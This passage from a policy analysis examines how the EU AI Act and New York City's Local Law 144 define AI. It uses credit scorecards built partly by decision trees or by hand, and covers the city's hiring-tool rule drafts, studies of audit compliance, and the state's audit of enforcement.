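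For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree set the ranges by searching for the cuts that most reduced entropy without breaking the constraints. A second program then chose the variables. It started with none, and at each step it tried every remaining variable and added the one that most improved the model's average precision, a measure explained below. After each addition, it checked for variables that largely duplicated the others. It stopped when the best improvement was less than 0.002.

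For the manual scorecard, the researchers began with tables that split each variable into ranges holding equal numbers of people. The income table shows why they could not stop there. Among people with a recorded income, 8.80% of the poorest sixth defaulted, against 9.12% of the next sixth. Risk has to fall as income rises, so those two ranges broke the constraint. The researchers moved the cuts by hand, again and again, to raise the variable's information value:

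IV = Σ (g − b) ln(g / b)

Here g is the share of all good borrowers who fall in a range, b is the share of all bad borrowers who do, and the logarithm is the range's weight of evidence. A variable scores high if its ranges hold very different shares of the two groups. In section 1's example of 1,000 borrowers, a cut at an income of 3,000 gives an information value of 0.46 and a cut at 5,000 gives 0.25, so a person using this measure prefers the same cut as the entropy algorithm. The researchers set aside variables whose ranges they could not make both compliant and easy to explain, and kept every other variable with an information value of at least 0.02.

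### Nearly equal accuracy

| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | decision tree | people |
| Variables | stepwise program | people |
| Weights | logistic regression | logistic regression |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Level | 3a | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In 10,000 such pairs, the semi-automated scorecard would rank about 15 more correctly than the manual one.

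Average precision concentrates on the risky end of the list. To calculate it, analysts rank the borrowers from most to least risky, work out at each defaulter what share of the people listed so far defaulted, and average those shares. If a list of five people has defaulters in first and third place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. A random ranking of this dataset's borrowers would score about 0.07, because so few of them default. The researchers prefer this measure for credit data because a model can achieve a high AUROC while performing poorly on a small group of defaulters. The gap between the scorecards is also bigger on this measure, with the manual one scoring about 4% lower.

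Both gaps come from a single split of the data, and the researchers give no margin of error. Another split might widen the AUROC difference or reverse it.

The two scorecards give almost identical points for late payments. For payments 30 to 59 days late, the semi-automated scorecard gives 8 points for none, −13 for one and −28 for two or more, and the manual scorecard gives 8, −14 and −29. The tree's ranges match the researchers' for this variable and for the two that count longer delays, but differ for income.

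| Monthly income, semi-automated | Points | Monthly income, manual | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 3 | missing | 2 |
| up to 3,332.50 | −5 | up to 3,000 | −3 |
| up to 3,920.50 | −3 | up to 5,000 | −2 |
| up to 4,621.50 | −3 | up to 7,000 | 0 |
| up to 5,563.50 | −1 | up to 10,000 | 2 |
| up to 6,550.50 | 0 | above 10,000 | 5 |
| up to 7,656.50 | 2 | | |
| up to 10,284 | 4 | | |
| above 10,284 | 6 | | |

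The researchers' opening example, described in section 1, has −4 instead of −3 for the lowest manual range. With the values in this table, an applicant's income points differ by at most three between the scorecards, and a three-point difference changes the odds by about 11%.

Other variables matter more to individual applicants. The tree divided the share of available credit that people use into ten ranges, while the researchers divided it into five. Someone who uses 55% of their available credit gets −12 points on the semi-automated scorecard and 0 on the manual one, a difference that changes the odds by a factor of about 1.5. The scorecards also share only five of their six variables. For the sixth, the stepwise program chose the ratio of debt payments to income, while the researchers chose the number of mortgages and other property loans. A lender that switched scorecards would keep nearly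 the same overall accuracy but could reject some applicants it had previously accepted and accept others in their place.

### Why the last step is not enough

An inspector who looked only at the final model would find a logistic regression in both cases and put both scorecards at level 1. Poretschkin and Naeven call this wrong for the semi-automated scorecard, because a tree had already built the structure before the regression fitted the weights. Looking only at an earlier step can also mislead. A program that cuts income into ranges is not an AI system by itself, because it produces no prediction, recommendation or decision, but it can make the scoring system that uses those ranges an AI system. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that a classification has to cover the whole workflow, from the raw data to the finished table.

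The German Banking Industry Committee also wants to judge a system as a whole, but its criteria leave more room for argument about the ranges. It would count a method that alters the "transformation" of variables in a data-driven way, as a tree does when it cuts income into ranges. It would not count methods that perform only "supporting or preparatory tasks" and have traceable effects. A lender could call binning preparation, as many textbooks do, but that argument would be weak for these scorecards because the weights of evidence fix the relative points of a variable's ranges before the regression starts.

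The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) recommended expressly excluding linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring, on the grounds that a small, stable set of numbers fully explains how such models work. The Fraunhofer scorecards are hard to tell apart by that standard, since each is a fixed list of points for six variables. The exclusion would not cover regressions that form part of "more complex AI systems", but the ECB did not specify whether a scorecard would count as such a system if a tree set its ranges and was not used afterwards.

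### Moving a scorecard down the scale

People can change a scorecard's level by how they intervene in building it. The tree gave −3 points to two neighbouring income ranges, and an expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven say the binning would remain at level 3a, because the expert would only be tidying a structure that came from the data. If the expert instead replaced the tree's cuts with new ones, as in the manual scorecard, the tree's level would no longer count.

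To bring the semi-automated scorecard down to level 1, experts would have to choose the variables themselves and redraw every range, not just the income ranges. The tree also split the other variables into ranges, and under the researchers' rule the highest level found anywhere in the workflow applies to the whole system. For the late-payment variables, the experts might choose exactly the ranges the tree had found, and then only the development records would show any change.

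How much a lender would gain from this depends on where a court draws the line.

| Lowest level that counts as AI | What people must decide to take Table C outside the definition |
|---|---|
| 1 | ranges, variables and weights |
| 2 | ranges and variables |
| 3 | ranges |

If the ICCL is right that the Act covers logistic regression, the line is at level 1 and the manual scorecard is an AI system too. To stay outside the definition, a lender would then need experts to set the weights as well, and the Fraunhofer experiment did not measure how much that would reduce accuracy. If the line is at level 2 or 3, the experiment suggests that a lender could avoid the classification with perhaps a few days of expert work and a loss of only 0.0015 in AUROC.

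A firm could therefore redesign a scorecard to escape the Act, but this does not show that any firm has done so. Two documents suggest that banks know about the distinction. Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), a consultancy's advice to banks, describes regressions with manually selected variables and fixed weights as probably outside the definition, and warns that automatic selection or periodic refitting may bring a model inside it. In their position paper, German banks lobby over the same distinction. Neither document reports a redesign, and a bank may have good reasons unrelated to the Act for drawing ranges by hand, such as having to explain them to customers.

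A lender that can avoid the definition by reorganising its development work still has an incentive to do so, and will at least want to know how much it would cost.

Uncertainty can also lead organisations to treat more models as AI than the definition requires. Villalobos-Quesada reports that overly cautious readings have already appeared in the author's own research group, and cites a Dutch non-governmental organisation that advises others to "err on the side of caution". An organisation that follows this advice would treat even a level 1 model as AI, so it would gain nothing by rearranging the work between experts and programs.

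### Problems with the scale

The scale is meant to grade the influence of data, but data also heavily influenced the manual scorecard. The researchers looked at default rates for each range, moved the boundaries and checked whether the information value had risen. A decision tree does the same kind of search, but faster. The researchers kept variables with an information value of at least 0.02, a rule that needs no judgement once the ranges are set. A program that applied this rule would be selecting variables from data, which is level 2. Poretschkin and Naeven nevertheless put the manual binning at level 0 because, they reasoned, humans had determined the structure.

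The Act gives this some support, because Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined "solely" by people. But that word may not fit ranges that people adjusted using 105,000 repayment records. If a court considered where the information came from instead of who adjusted the ranges, it would find much less difference between the two scorecards.

Partial redesigns are even harder to classify. An expert might round the tree's cut at 3,332.50 to 3,300. The researchers give setting a new cut as an example of overruling the tree, but they treat a change that keeps the tree's structure as a minor adjustment, and this change does both. They give no test for cases between overruling the tree and making a minor adjustment. A lender could make many small changes and argue that together they amount to a human design.

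The boundary between levels 2 and 3a also depends partly on the number of options. In a footnote, the researchers consider a variable that runs from 0 to 100, with cuts allowed only at whole numbers. There are 99 possible places for one cut and 4,851 possible pairs of places for two. A person could list those options in advance, so the researchers would not put such a search at level 3. Ten cuts allow more than 15 trillion arrangements, so the data effectively determine which one is used. The law does not specify how many options are too many, although classification would depend on that number if the line were drawn at level 3. The late-payment variables, with one or two cuts each, might be only at level 2 even when a tree sets their ranges.

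The researchers also assume that the highest-level component sets the level of the whole system, and they admit to having introduced this assumption tacitly. The rule prevents a developer from hiding a neural network by surrounding it with hand-written rules, but it ignores how much each component matters. If people set the ranges for five variables and a decision tree set them for a sixth that moved scores by only a few points, the whole scorecard would be at level 3a. The European Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically" and wants authorities to consider a system's specific architecture and functionality, which is hard to reconcile with a rule based only on the most advanced component.

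The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) presents a proposal to weigh three factors together: how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how much know-how the system creates while operating, and how far its outputs are formally undetermined. The Fraunhofer scorecards would rate almost equally on these factors because both were developed from the same records, neither learns in use, and each always gives the same applicant the same score. This approach would therefore remove most of the incentive to redraw ranges, though someone would still have to decide how much of each factor is enough.

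The experiment used one dataset with fewer people and variables than lenders typically have. Poretschkin and Naeven say this does not limit their analysis, and they are right about the classification, since a tree is at level 3a however many borrowers it sorts. But the small loss of accuracy in this experiment is weak evidence about how much a large bank would lose by avoiding classification as AI. Lenders often start with hundreds of candidate variables. Experts would need far longer to draw ranges for all of them, and might miss more that an automatic search would find.

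The researchers designed their framework mainly for systems built from data, and they suggest extending it to symbolic AI, which reasons with encoded knowledge. A medical expert system that combines doctors' rules to reach a diagnosis learns nothing from data, so it would be at level 0, which they consider certainly not AI. Yet the Commission includes early systems of this kind in its definition.

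## New York City: whether a computer chose the inputs and weights

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) on applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

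The city's Administrative Code defines an AEDT as a "computational process" that is "derived from" one or more of machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics and artificial intelligence. The process must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Under the statute alone, Table B would almost certainly qualify, because logistic regression is a form of statistical modeling. Even Table A might qualify if its experts had studied staff turnover figures before setting the points, because the statute sets no obvious minimum for what counts as "data analytics".

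The statute excludes tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and databases, but only if the tool does not support or replace discretionary decisions and "does not materially impact natural persons". A spreadsheet that ranks applicants supports or replaces such decisions and materially impacts the applicants, so an employer cannot avoid the law just by keeping a scorecard in a spreadsheet.

### The city's test for the technique

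The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rule that explains it. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) treats the statute's four terms, including machine learning and artificial intelligence, as one group of "mathematical, computer-based techniques" and sets two conditions for belonging to that group.

The technique must generate a prediction or a classification. A prediction is an expected outcome, such as a candidate's fit or likelihood of success. A classification assigns a person to a group, for example by skills or aptitude. This condition excludes very little, because a points table assesses a candidate's fit whether a person or a computer set the points, and a rule that sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject" classifies them.

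The other condition is much harder to meet. A computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, "the relative importance placed on those inputs" and, "if applicable", other parameters of the model. It must do this to improve accuracy. In a points table, the inputs are the variables and their relative importance is the weights. The cutoffs between ranges are most naturally read as other parameters, although a regression often treats each range as a separate yes-or-no input.

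Table B is hard to classify because people chose its variables and ranges, and a computer fitted only the weights. It falls outside the definition if the computer must have helped both to choose the inputs and to set the weights, but inside if helping with either is enough.

The words "if applicable" support the stricter interpretation. They qualify only the other parameters, which suggests that a computer must always help to identify both the inputs and the weights. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, also supports this interpretation. It omits "at least in part" and describes techniques that identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters.

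The looser interpretation is probably better because it fits the statute's term "statistical modeling". Analysts who build statistical models commonly choose the variables themselves and have a computer calculate the weights, so the stricter interpretation would exclude much of what the term ordinarily means. An employer with a Table B would still have a respectable argument against the looser interpretation.

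A small change in how the employer develops the table would remove the doubt. If analysts give a program ten variables and it drops two that do not improve accuracy, the computer has helped to identify the inputs as well as the weights, so the technique meets the condition on either interpretation. Some forms of regression drop such variables automatically by setting their weights to zero.

Employers have had little official help with such questions. The department's slides for its *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) advised them to "consult experts" on whether a tool meets the definition. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told a City Council committee that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". In *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* (2023),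 the employment lawyers Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm found the rule and the published answers helpful but thought many critical questions remained open.

### How the rule changed between drafts

The department published its first draft, the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), in September 2022, and a second notice with the same title (2022) that December. It published the final version in April 2023.

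| | September 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, or training and testing data | required | required | not required |
| Computer identifies other parameters | required | required | required "if applicable" |
| Effect of the output on other conclusions | "overrule or modify" | "overrule" | "overrule" |
| Basis for comparing groups' scores in an audit | average score | share above the median | share above the median |

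The largest change to the technique test was the removal of a third condition, which required developers to refine the inputs and parameters "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". With training and testing data, a developer fits a model to some of the records and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits of the data. With 1,000 past hires, for example, a developer might fit the model to 800 and test it on the other 200, then repeat until every record has been in a test group once. The results can help the developer decide which variables to keep.

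Both drafts would probably have excluded a regression that an employer fitted to all its records without holding any back for testing. That employer would not have needed the bias audit required of one that built and tested its model more carefully. The department said it changed this part of the definition "to expand its scope", and that it made the final round of changes in response to issues commenters had raised.

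At least one commenter, Mike Fetzer, wanted a narrower law. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, Fetzer recommended striking "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" and adopting Congress's 2020 definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning. Fetzer argued that this would keep the law focused and avoid conflicts with federal agencies that already used those definitions. Congress defined machine learning by a system's ability to "automatically learn and improve" from data, so an employer could have argued that the definition excluded a regression with fixed weights. The department could not have removed words from a statute by rule. As an alternative, Fetzer suggested adding an explanation of cross-validation to the third condition, but the department deleted that condition.

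NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked for an exemption for health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year, about 29 per job, and said it needed data analytics to process them. Its main objection was to the notice period, which it expected to prolong staff shortages.

The change to the audit calculation matters especially for points tables. The first draft divided a group's average score by the average of the highest-scoring group. If two groups average 50 and 60 points, the ratio is 0.83. An employer could raise it to 0.98 by adding 500 points to everyone's score, without changing anyone's rank. Under the final rule, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, and adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change those shares. In the department's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of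 men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, but laws against discrimination still apply.

### How much the score must count

A tool that meets the technique test is an AEDT only if it also substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the department's final rule, an employer satisfies this condition in any of three ways:

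- It relies solely on the simplified output.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The department's slides illustrate all three with software that screens résumés. The software may decide alone who gets an interview, or its score may count for more than people's scores. In the example of overruling, recruiters select ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

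The condition applies at each stage of hiring, because the department counts screening as an employment decision. An employer that uses only a score to choose 20 of 200 applicants to interview needs an audit, even if the managers who make the final choice never see the score. The law does not cover a search for people who have not yet applied.

Critics thought this part of the rule was narrower than the statute. The law firm Proskauer observed in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* that the first draft narrowed some of the law's broader language. The department narrowed it again by deleting "or modify". Many speakers at the January 2023 hearing discussed the narrower definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023).

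Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, wanted the department to restore those words and to drop the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion. Its letter is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The firm predicted that employers would describe every use of an algorithm as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor dominated, and that violations would be hard to uncover and harder to prove. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to make sole reliance on the output the only way to meet the condition. It worried that the regulations would make it harder for businesses to review large numbers of résumés during a labour shortage.

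The department accepted neither proposal. Carter, Capezza and Piercey, three lawyers who compared the drafts, noted in *NYC Issues Final Rules for AI-Based Workplace Decision-Making Tools* that this part of the final rule was unchanged from the December draft.

### Two employers with different weights

Suppose an employer interviews every applicant and combines a regression score with marks from two interviewers, all out of 100. If the score counts for 40% and each interview for 30%, the score outweighs every other criterion and meets the condition, even though the interviewers supply 60% of the total. If the score counts for 30% and each interview for 35%, the score counts for less than either interview, and the employer appears to need no audit.

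| Candidate | Regression score | Interview marks | Total at 40/30/30 | Total at 30/35/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 70 and 70 | 78 | 76 |
| Y | 50 | 80 and 80 | 68 | 71 |

Both interviewers prefer Y, but X gets the job under either set of weights. Y could argue that even at 30% the score overruled two human conclusions. The employer would reply that the interviewers gave marks rather than reaching conclusions, and that the score only shifted the total. The deletion of "or modify" strengthens the employer's reply.

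The rule also does not specify how to measure weight. At 30%, the 40-point gap in the regression scores moves the totals by 12 points, while the 10-point gap in each interviewer's marks moves them by 3.5. The score therefore has more than three times the effect of either interview, despite its lower official weight. The rule does not define "criterion" either. The first employer could treat its two interviews as one criterion worth 60% and argue that its 40% score no longer had the largest weight.

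### The three tables in hiring

A hypothetical call centre gives applicants points for experience, a typing test and the length of their last job. It interviews the 50 highest scorers and rejects everyone else. The call centre relies solely on the score at this stage, so whether it needs an audit depends on how it chose the criteria and the points for each.

For Table A, the call centre's managers choose the variables, ranges and points. No computer identifies any of these, so the table is outside the law even though it alone decides who gets an interview. For Table B, managers choose the variables and ranges, and a regression fits the weights to records of 2,000 past employees, some of whom stayed for a year. That table is probably covered, subject to the dispute about "at least in part". Table C is clearly covered, because a program searches 60 answers on the application form and chooses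 the variables, ranges and weights that best predict who will stay.

Some keyword filters meet this test and others do not. The department gives "categorizing a candidate's resume based on key words" as an example of simplified output, but this illustrates only the form an output may take, so such a filter is an AEDT only if its technique also meets the test. If a recruiter decides to reject every résumé that lacks the word "Spanish", a person has chosen the only input and its effect. If a program compares the résumés of successful and unsuccessful employees and finds the words that best separate them, a computer has identified both the inputs and their importance.

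A rule that rejects anyone with less than three years' experience classifies applicants and may be the sole reason for a rejection, but the law does not cover it if a manager chose the minimum. Suppose the manager instead has a program find the number of years that best predicts success, and it also arrives at three. The computer has identified a parameter but not the input, and with only one input there is no relative importance to work out. On the looser interpretation, the law might cover this rule, even though it is identical to the one the manager chose.

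| Tool used alone to screen applicants | What a computer identified | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | nothing | no |
| Table B | weights | probably |
| Table C | variables, ranges and weights | yes |
| Keyword filter that a recruiter wrote | nothing | no |
| Keyword filter that a program learned | words and weights | yes |
| Minimum years that a manager chose | nothing | no |
| Minimum years that a program found | the cut-off | uncertain |

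If the call centre interviewed everyone and gave the score a weight of 30%, with two interview marks weighted at 35% each, even Table C would probably be outside the law. Table A is outside it whatever the score's weight.

### Tables that a computer fitted once

After the regression has run, Table B's weights stay fixed and the call centre's software only adds points. The rule covers techniques for which a computer "identifies" the inputs and weights. The call centre could argue that the present tense excludes its software, which no longer identifies them.

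This argument is weak because the verb describes the technique, not the finished tool. Whenever someone runs a logistic regression, a computer identifies the weights. The statute covers any process "derived from" such a technique, so the tool's origin matters. The words "at least in part" concern how much of the work the computer did, not when it did it, and neither the statute nor the rule requires a tool to keep learning. If Table B was covered when the call centre introduced it, it probably stays covered as long as the centre uses it to screen applicants. The European Commission's guidelines reach a similar result by placing inference mainly in the building phase.

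Rounding the fitted weights to whole points would not take the call centre's scoring rule outside the law, because a computer would still have identified the weights in part. The rule might fall outside the law if a manager chose every weight instead. But if the manager started from the regression's results, the new table could still be "derived from" statistical modeling.

It is less clear whether the law covers a recruiter who adds up Table B's points on paper. A computer made the table, and adding is arguably a "computational process", but the department describes an AEDT as "a computer-based tool".

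### The rule in force in 2026

The city's own pages show no 2026 amendment to the rule, although some web pages claim there was one. In July 2026, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page for the rule listed it as adopted and effective from 5 July 2023, with no later amendment. In August, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the 2021 law, the 2023 rule and the answers from 2023. The statutory definition in the Administrative Code also matches the enacted text on intro.nyc, a website that publishes City Council legislation.

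An amendment does not seem to be planned either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists changes to the chapter that contains the hiring rule, but they concern matters such as hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral costs and tax preparers. The agenda is not conclusive, because the department's first draft of the hiring rule was missing from that year's agenda too. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed proposed rules on junk fees and AI chatbots, and advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. A state audit in December 2025 called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so employers may face stricter enforcement of the existing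 text.

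## Compliance with New York's hiring law and the room its definition leaves

Few employers have published the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires. In an early search, Fleischer-Black found only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

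They contrast that 2% with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applications. The gap doesn't measure lawbreaking, because tracking software may only store applications or apply filters that a recruiter wrote, and neither use makes it an AEDT. Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers.

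### A search by 155 students

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a determined job seeker could find. They recruited 155 students from a lecture course at Cornell University and gave them an hour of training. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and recorded anything that might be relevant. The researchers then checked these records and discarded any unrelated to the law.

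| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The count of notices is probably too low, because an employer may send the notice directly to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs. The reports were also hard to find, and follow-up emails to employers turned up two that the search had missed.

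The 5% figure is a poor estimate for the city as a whole. Most employers on the researchers' list had recently hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs dominate the sample. The researchers also added the employers from their pilot search, which had found 14 with published reports, and then drew 391 names at random from a list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, the sample would have included about 11 of them. Most of the 18 reports may therefore have come from employers already known to have published one, and the rate among the others may have been closer to 2%.

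### Why a missing report proves little

Employers judge for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their tools, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that judgement. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", whether or not the employer has complied.

The students found reports for 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city and none for the other 253. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish depends on how many of these employers used covered tools, which the search could not show. If all 267 did, the rate was 5%. If only 28 did, it was 50%, and if only the 14 with reports did, it was 100%.

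The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. An employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the definition doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, which is a breach if it keeps using the tool in the meantime. It may have an audit but prefer to keep it private. It may send notices only by email or post, or may have published its documents somewhere hard to find.

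A published report doesn't prove that a tool is covered either. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer saying that, in the employer's opinion, the tool was not an AEDT. Cautious firms may publish audits that the law doesn't require, so there may be fewer covered tools than published reports.

Wright and colleagues also sent employers 387 follow-up emails and received 26 completed surveys, in which 23 employers said the law did not apply to them. The researchers do not break down the reasons, so the 23 could include firms with no tool, firms whose recruiters give a score little weight, and firms that had misunderstood the law. Because the response rate was 7%, these answers are also weak evidence about the employers that did not reply.

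### What auditors heard from their clients

Interviews with people in the auditing business give a better idea of how employers reasoned. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for an audit. The interviewees' accounts of employers are second-hand, but they had seen companies decide whether to pay for an audit.

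The interviewees objected strongly to employers' freedom to decide whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision. One said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and another called it too open to interpretation. A third described clients whose first question was whether an audit was a good use of resources. Groves and colleagues conclude that most companies considered their tools exempt, although they did not survey companies to count how many did.

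They also argue that the law's reach depends in practice on what "substantially assist" means, because they know of no product that fully replaces human decisions in hiring. That last claim is too sweeping for the early stages of recruitment, where a score alone may decide who gets an interview.

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments from January 2023, when the city was still writing its rule. They found that civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, while industry wanted to keep it. Tool vendors also lobbied for narrower definitions and for exceptions. The researchers' interviewees considered the "last-minute addition" of this wording a major cause of the law's failure, but the phrase was already in the 2021 law.

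Some employers seem to have exempted themselves by mistake. In several of the statements the Cornell students collected, employers assured applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools. Sole reliance is only one of three ways to meet the reliance condition, so such an employer may still need an audit and could be breaking the law without knowing it. Columbia News Service made the same mistake in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), which described the audit duty as applying to employers that "depend solely on AI to screen applicants".

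### The state's audit of enforcement

The city is better placed than researchers to find out what an employer does. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can issue subpoenas, although the firm discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer protection. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the department enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025.

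Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary of the Comptroller's report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which offers services for the bias audits the law requires and would therefore benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the department had evaluated 32 companies with published bias audits, and that the companies' names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

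The department found one instance of non-compliance among the 32, according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The Comptroller said the findings differed because the department's staff had not used their formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. One company may account for several potential violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

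Both reviews were poorly suited to detecting avoidance. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had either accepted that the law covered them or decided to act as if it did. The sample therefore excluded any employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt or ignored the law. The Comptroller's findings are good evidence that the department checked published audits badly, but they don't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

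The department depended mostly on complaints to find such employers, and its complaint system worked badly. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also rarely know they have anything to complain about, because they cannot see which tool an employer uses or how much its score counts.

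The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The small number of complaints is weak support for the first claim, because few test calls got through. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews, tool demonstrations and system documentation.

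The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that, in the Comptroller's view, the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempts it.

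Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that the department has gained money, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an approach to AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department is therefore more likely to pay closer attention to Local Law 144, but it has many other laws to enforce, and its priorities also include pricing and subscriptions.

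### Exemption, human review and disregard

Low publication could mean that employers have no covered tool, have arranged human review so that the reliance condition is not met, or are ignoring the law. The available evidence suggests that all three happen, but it is too weak to show how common each is.

The main evidence that employers fall outside the law's scope is the 23 survey answers, which are only the employers' own opinions. A clearer case is a company that told the researchers it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service also reported in a headline that wary employers were stepping back. An employer that stops using a tool does not need an audit, and Wright and colleagues consider this kind of reconsideration one of the law's more likely effects. They add that nobody knows whether it reduces discrimination, because the recruiters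 who take over may be more biased than the tool.

The best evidence on human review is the auditors' accounts of how clients used the words "substantially assist". The clients may have changed how they hire, or may just have described it in a convenient way. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 200 applicants, and recruiters read all 200 applications before choosing 50 people to interview. If they choose 48 of the tool's 50, their review has changed little. If they choose 25, they have clearly used other criteria as well, although chance would produce an overlap of only about 12 or 13.

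A large overlap would not settle the matter, because recruiters and the tool may value the same experience. An investigator would also want to know whether recruiters saw the scores before they read the applications, and how they explained any disagreements with them. None of the research on Local Law 144 described here compared scores with decisions in this way. The interviews and demonstrations that the department has promised could supply some of this evidence.

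The evidence of deliberate disregard is more direct, though it is anonymous and nobody has counted the cases. Wright and colleagues, who worked on the companion study, report that several audit providers told Groves and colleagues about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post the results. These employers could not easily claim that they had misunderstood the definition.

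Employers had a reason to keep their audit results private. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US discrimination law, regulators look more closely at a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. The penalty for failing to publish, at $1,500 a day, could reach $547,500 in a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more. The city's weak enforcement also made a penalty unlikely.

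The published results are consistent with selective publication. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, whereas people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Missing data could also help explain the good results. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below 0.8 if auditors accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

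### The technique condition and the reliance condition

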